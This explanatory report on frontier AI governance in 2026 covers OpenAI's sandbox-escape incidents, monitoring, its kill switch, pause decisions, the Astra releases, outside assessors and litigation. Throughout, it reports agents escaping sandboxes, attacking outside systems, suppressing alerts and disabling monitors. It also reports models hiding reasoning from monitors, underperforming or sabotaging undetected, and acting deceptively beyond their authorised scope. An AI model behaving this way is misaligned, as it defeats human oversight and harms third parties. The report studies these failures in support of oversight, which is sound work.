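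By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number depends on what one counts as an incident.

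### Bad tests or a faulty system

Much of the evidence from July points to badly designed tests. OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks, connected them to a service they could all write to, and left its monitors off. It later found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. In Anthropic's Siren test, attempts to leave the sandbox also became far less common once the instructions described the sandbox's rules.

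Other evidence suggests that the problem lay in the models themselves. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training then reinforced these attempts. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. A hacking test can't explain the long-horizon model's behaviour, because it wasn't taking one. An agent that writes that an attack is probably unauthorised and then carries it out hasn't simply misunderstood its instructions. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

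Nobody has yet shown how much of the behaviour came from training. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

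A developer can't wait for that answer before its next test, and it doesn't need to, because it already has reason to repair both the tests and the training. Better test conditions make attacks rarer, but if even one in a hundred of 700 agents attacked, that would be seven agents, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. Repairing only the tests would also leave a model that may look for the next configuration error. If the developer repaired only the training, it would have to trust that the repair worked in situations nobody has tested.

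### What OpenAI requires before release

OpenAI's November account requires safety reviews between research, internal use and release. An internal advisory group may take part in these reviews, and a board committee may oversee them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) lists four layers of protection: alignment, security measures such as sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring with a response. Nearly all the performance figures for these measures come from OpenAI.

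#### Isolation

During research, sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI admits that a more capable model might still get past these barriers.

OpenAI's own tests support that admission. Before resuming training in October, it had teams of agents try to escape the system. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in a data-compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which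 is a narrower claim than saying no route exists.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. The first checks a model's activations for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the whole transcript and decide whether to alert a person. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as staff use of Codex.

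A replay of the July incident by OpenAI showed that these monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve how well its monitors detect such behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they detect unfamiliar behaviour. The 15-minute alert in September is better evidence because that incident was new.

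Agents might also evade the monitors. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them in October that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

#### Stopping a job

In November, OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

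1. A researcher starts a job and receives an identification number for it. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends Control Room the number.
4. Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests. If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses every job's requests.

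OpenAI says its kill switch cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. The job's other software may keep running, but it gets no new output from the model. The design doesn't rely on each research team to write its own shutdown code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

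The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before a person began to look. If that happened again, an agent issuing a command every five seconds would issue 216 commands before anyone looked, and seven more while Control Room stopped it. Faster detection would therefore help much more than reducing the 35 seconds to zero.

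### Decisions to pause

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, for different reasons:

| Work that stopped | Trigger | Length | Needed to resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use of the long-horizon model | Repeated attempts to get around restrictions | Over by 20 July, with limited access | New evaluations and monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger security that had withstood test attacks |
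| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same concerns | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards |
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new controls | Possible "critical" hacking ability | From 7 August, with different restart dates for different jobs | A move to more secure systems |
| Training and testing of the most capable models | Internet access on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | An investigation, repairs and better shutdown |

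The length of the two-week pause and the date of 28 August come from OpenAI's earlier announcements, including *Path to Astra*.

The Astra pause is the only one in the table triggered by a capability threshold alone. The others followed something a model had already done. Capability thresholds would not have detected the problem with the long-horizon model, which was how it tended to use its abilities.

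The decision on 27 June not to pause probably had the worst consequences. The on-call staff seem to have let the activity continue because it was linked to a hacking test. The alert was real, so OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required a pause if the company had rated it serious enough.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic also delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Employees of both companies said some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. Anthropic added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

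### Realistic tests and contained ones

Isolation makes a test safer but less like real use. OpenAI's technical report explains that the company's old network rules were a compromise, because some jobs needed web pages or software packages. The company's researchers now have to build what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". Testers can't see how the agent treats strangers' websites if that world contains none, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested if the world looks artificial. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that the tests companies publish may already fail to represent the settings where they use their models.

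Isolating an agent can lead it to attempt an escape. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't reach. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break into the shared service to get online. A developer that disconnects its sandboxes without checking whether tasks need internet access will create more impossible tasks like this one. OpenAI now trains models with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

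The developer of the example agent can reduce the conflict by using different environments for the two kinds of evaluation. A test of hacking ability needs a realistic target and full effort from the agent, but it doesn't need real websites or genuine office work. The developer can run it with safeguards off on an isolated network. A test of how the agent behaves in the office needs realistic email, files and web pages, and mock mail servers and copied websites can supply most of these. The safeguards can stay on during this test because customers will have them too.

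Some questions will remain until the agent works with real people and changing websites. The developer could then let a few dozen employees use it for work in which they can undo any mistake, while recording all its actions and blocking its access to its weights and the monitoring software. The developer would learn less in a month than if it gave all 2,000 employees full access, but it would also have much less damage to repair.

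These measures take money and time. Monitoring needs extra computing, and OpenAI describes significant delays to its research. A company that takes these measures may fall behind competitors that don't. But Hugging Face had to deal with an attack from a test it had no part in, and nobody had asked it whether faster research was worth that risk.

### Laws that apply before release

Three American laws mention internal use: California's SB 53 (already in force), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to Transformer, the first two require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review whether their safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using one extensively internally.

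Neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send California's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but the summaries are private and the office can't order a company to change anything. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits to check whether developers follow their safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. One legal specialist quoted in Transformer thinks the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

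Other duties begin only at release. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model when the developer makes it available to others. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though it is less clear how the Act treats a model that the developer's staff already rely on every day. OpenAI's own framework, which the company can change, goes further and requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

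## Deciding whether to release the system and who checks

After a period of internal use, the developer of the example agent can release it in full, release it with some abilities removed, offer it only to selected users, delay it or withhold it. Each choice calls for different evidence:

| Choice | What the developer needs to show |
| --- | --- |
| Full release | Every claim in the safety case holds when strangers use the agent |
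| Release with abilities removed | The remaining abilities are safe enough, and users can't restore the others |
| Release to selected users | The developer knows who they are, can see what they do and can keep everyone else out |
| Delay | The evidence or the safeguards have a specific gap that more work could close |
| Withhold | No available safeguard makes the risk acceptable |

Suppose the tests support every claim about office work, but 10,000 error-free payments in the mock bank can't rule out an error rate of 3 in 10,000. The developer could release the agent without its bank connection. Users could still ask the agent to log in to the bank's website through the browser, so the developer would also have to block banking sites and test whether people can get around the block. Alternatively, the developer could offer payments only to 500 accountants who approve each payment. It would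 then need evidence that the accountants read what they approve, since the office workers in the earlier trial soon stopped reading the agent's requests.

A developer needs less evidence to delay a model than to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August because the model's hacking ability might be critical. But a delay with no stated end is hard to distinguish from a decision to withhold the model, so the developer should say in advance which result would end the delay.

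### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

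OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking someone on its own. To guard against criminals, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used software to detect them, and set stricter limits on accounts that looked risky. According to eWeek, the standard version refuses even to write a demonstration of an attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers could use the strongest hacking abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

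In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Refusal training alone would not reliably stop an attacker who keeps trying, so the detection software and the limits on access matter too.

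The model also became better at resisting hidden instructions in web pages and documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If one in 1,000 of the example agent's weekly tasks contained such an attack, successful attacks would fall from about 7,500 a week to 420.

#### Evidence about Astra's own behaviour

To limit the danger from the model itself, OpenAI relied mainly on alignment training, with monitoring as a second layer. It built a simulated benchmark from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks,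 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

These results are encouraging, but a test modelled on a famous incident mainly shows whether the model will repeat that incident. The Next Web reported in late September that the UK AI Security Institute got quite different results in its own simulation. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to explain how the test with tempting targets related to Astra's training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

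The second layer had become weaker too. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these failures came largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. But monitoring is meant to catch problems when alignment training has failed, so a model's good behaviour elsewhere doesn't make up for weak monitoring. Transformer added that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which makes its good results in alignment tests harder to interpret.

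OpenAI made a stronger case that it had restricted Astra's hacking abilities than that Astra would behave well on its own. Outsiders can attack a refusal system repeatedly and count how often it fails. The claim about Astra's behaviour depended more on tests that the model might recognise as tests.

#### Who made the decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence but have no vote under the framework.

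Before approving OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with the company that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Although the review is legally required, the committee's members work within the company they are judging.

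### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI abandoned the October launch of its successor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model had improved on "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. But it was more deceptive than the earlier model and tried to use external tools even when doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

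Persistence may explain both the improvement and the failures. A model that gives up less easily has more chances to look for a way around a restriction, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did. If the example agent starts completing more tasks, that would be a reason to recheck how often it exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring as a backup for imperfect alignment, but it did not rely on monitoring to make up for the new model's faults. A monitor may stop an unauthorised command, but it is less useful when a model gives a misleading account of work it was allowed to do. The only remedies were to train the new model further or keep it from users.

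OpenAI based the decision on its own judgement of the model's behaviour, not on a capability threshold or a legal order. Neither press account gives a number for the standard the model missed, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed narrowly or badly. They also can't tell whether OpenAI, which still had GPT-6 Astra on sale, would apply the same standard to a model it needed more.

### The argument from competition

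Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before the news that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic made the decision to release under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. At both companies, people who want to hold back a model have to answer the objection that a rival will release something similar anyway.

The objection depends on how many users would switch to a rival's agent and how safe that agent is. At full use, the example agent would take 20 harmful actions a week if it only just met its requirement. If the developer withholds it and three quarters of the expected users choose a rival's agent that is equally safe, that agent will take 15 harmful actions a week on their behalf, so withholding prevents five. If the rival's agent does harm twice as often, it will take 30, which is ten more than if the developer had released its own.

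A developer making this calculation has to estimate how many users would switch and how dangerous the rival's agent is. It has an incentive to overestimate both, and it knows little about the rival's safeguards. The argument is also much weaker if the rival is six months behind, because software companies could use those months to repair flaws before criminals had an agent that could find them. Giving a hacking model to defenders first also gives them time to make repairs.

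Another difficulty is that every company can reason like this. Two developers might both prefer that neither releases a dangerous model, but each releases because it expects the other to, which confirms the other's prediction. A shared limit would help if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, proposed such a limit for monitorability after the company launched Astra, which was harder to monitor than its previous model. The Stack quotes him as saying that agreed bounds are in "everyone's interest" because they would avoid "races to the bottom".

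OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent a secret change, but a competitor's carelessness could still lead OpenAI to weaken its requirements.

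#### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that the least careful companies would otherwise set the pace. A company that falls behind may also lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, and its influence over what others do. Supporters can add that Anthropic might not have kept a promise to pause while its competitors continued, and that a conditional promise is more honest than one the company expects to break.

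A rule like Anthropic's, which requires a company to pause only if it has a significant lead, is least likely to apply when a pause is most needed. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another and each needs six months to build safeguards for its next model. None has a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three considered the danger severe. If one did have a two-month lead, it would lose that lead after pausing for two months and still have four months of work left.

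Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the condition holds. A company's lead depends on unreleased models, including its competitors', and the company decides for itself whether it is far enough ahead, even though pausing would hurt it. Anthropic could make the rule easier to check by stating how it measures a lead and having an outside body confirm the result.

The change keeps Anthropic's commitments on safeguards but removes the assurance that the company will stop if those safeguards aren't enough. Anthropic's argument is a reasonable one for a joint pause, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for slower development.

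### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside evaluators have tested OpenAI's models for years. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several groups secure access to early versions to test with their own methods. These arrangements left OpenAI with considerable control over what the evaluators published. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR still reported that the model cheated at a record rate, so OpenAI did not block every unwelcome finding, but readers can't know whether it removed anything.

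In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table combines ITPro's account of their tasks with limits described in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026):

| Assessor | Task | Limit on access or independence |
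| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold material for security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | It can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
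| Goodfire | Study models during training, and help correct faults | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the people with the most to report. An outsider is more likely to learn of a missed warning, like those before the Hugging Face attack, from a conversation than from a document the company selected.

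OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, because each additional person with access to model weights or customer conversations makes theft more likely. But the risk of theft doesn't explain why the company needs to approve interviews about its safety practices. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

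By December, Apollo itself was objecting. Six of its evaluators were to spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

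An assessment that finds no problems can be nearly worthless if its scope is narrow. Suppose the example agent's training has five stages, and one of them taught it to conceal failures. An assessor that examines one stage at random has a 20% chance of picking that one. If the developer chooses the stage, the assessor can't rely on even that chance. The assessor could still make a useful claim about the stage it examined, as long as neither party presents it as a conclusion about the whole agent.

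Independence also depends on what the assessor is paid to do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies let it use their models for free. Goodfire's dual role creates a different problem. Its help in correcting faults during training may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that has helped repair a model isn't the best judge of whether the repair worked.

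The four assessors can publish their findings, and OpenAI's terms provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and a period before publication to deal with sensitive problems. OpenAI still decides whether to release the system. The assessors' influence comes from publicity, so it depends on how specific their reports are and whether the assessors describe what they couldn't see.

### Auditors, regulators and courts

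OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor appointed under it could not make a company hand over records or stop a release.

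From 2028, Illinois law will require audits that check a developer only against its own safety plan. These audits will be most useful when the plan contains measurable claims, such as the example agent's limit of one harmful action in 10 million tasks, because the auditor can then ask for the test results and the record of grading disputes.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks in the EU, so the Commission knows whom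 to question.

These powers apply to models on the European market, and companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission is therefore more likely to correct a bad release decision than to prevent one. It also needs experts who can test frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it regulates.

#### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November to try to change its conduct. He argued that the company had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October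 disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. His first point is a fair objection to blaming OpenAI alone, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people. If a court treated voluntary disclosures mainly as evidence against the company that made them, other developers might disclose less. That would be a reason to make disclosure compulsory, so that the most open company isn't at a disadvantage.

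California wants court orders, repayment of money gained unfairly and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control, which OpenAI itself had reported, counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. A court order could have a much greater effect, because a judge can forbid a kind of testing or require particular safeguards. The state can also demand internal documents, and had already served an investigative subpoena in October, whereas OpenAI's assessors have to negotiate for what they see.

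No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Other plaintiffs want courts to act sooner. The American consumer group Public Citizen and several other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California did. They asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control their systems, according to the Russian trade site Sostav.

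In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework that would include independent oversight of advanced models. Business Standard notes that many governments now depend on the companies themselves for information about what their models can do.

### Checking again after release

A release decision depends on assumptions about how people will use the system and what its safeguards will catch. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. For the example agent, those conditions could include a new tool, a new way around the banking block or a sharp change in the kinds of work people give it.

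OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. If the task comes from software that connects to the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI warns that the monitor will stop some harmless tasks, including security work by defenders. The developer of the example agent should therefore track false alarms as well as misses. If the monitor wrongly stopped one task in 1,000, it would interrupt users 200,000 times a week, and many would learn to approve everything.

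#### A rule for withdrawal

Before release, the developer can set a weekly count of harmful actions at which it would restrict or withdraw the agent. An agent that only just meets its requirement would average 20 a week and would reach 35 by chance in about one week every 13 years. If an update doubled the average to 40, the count would reach 35 in roughly four weeks out of five. Restricting the agent at 35 would therefore catch most such changes within a week and rarely be a false alarm. These figures assume that harmful actions are independent and that the developer notices them all. If the monitor finds only half, the developer should expect an average of ten and set a lower limit. The developer should also restrict the agent after a single very serious action, regardless of the count.

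The developer also needs an alternative to offer users if it withdraws the new version. If withdrawal would leave 10 million people unable to work, managers will find reasons not to do it. Keeping the previous version ready makes withdrawal less disruptive, provided that the old version doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). The company could do this because it still controlled the weights, and it was easier because the public had never used the model.

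#### Periodic reassessment

For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety report it prepares under European rules. OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. A serious incident or a risky new use can prompt an earlier update. These unscheduled updates matter more than the scheduled ones because the time horizon of leading models may double in four months or less.

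Astra's first month on the market shows how quickly the assessed system can change. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. A week later it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was largely the same, but an agent that works continuously has more time to make a mistake and is watched less often by a person. A developer that reassessed only when it trained a new model would miss this change.

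Customers may also change a model by training it further on their own data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of such versions, and that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, criticised this change. A developer can't test every customer's version by hand, but it can run automated tests on each one and refuse to serve those that fail.

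#### Incidents and late disclosure

Under its incident plan, OpenAI accepts reports from automatic monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. It then judges how severe the incident is, looks for its cause and decides whether the law requires the company to report it. Outsiders are important to such a system, since Hugging Face was the first to detect the July attack.

An incident in Australia shows how slow disclosure can do harm. According to California's complaint, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. In late September, Rai mentioned an experimental model that had got into an Australian health system database. If this was one of the June incidents, the public may have waited about three months to hear of it. Meanwhile, other government agencies couldn't check their own systems for similar access, and the people who decided on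 Astra's release at the start of September may not have had all the evidence about how the company's agents behaved.

A developer often has good reasons to delay publishing a full account, since it may not yet understand the cause and the details could help criminals use the same flaw. It can still warn the owner of the affected system immediately. The developer of the example agent could commit to telling owners within 24 hours of identifying them, and to publishing a short notice within two weeks even if its investigation is incomplete. Separate deadlines would keep uncertainty about the cause from delaying the warning.

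State officials have begun to ask for this kind of information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of attorneys general who want OpenAI to explain how it tests and deploys its models. They made the request after the Hugging Face attack. An agreed list of what developers must report, and how soon, would let officials compare companies before the next incident.
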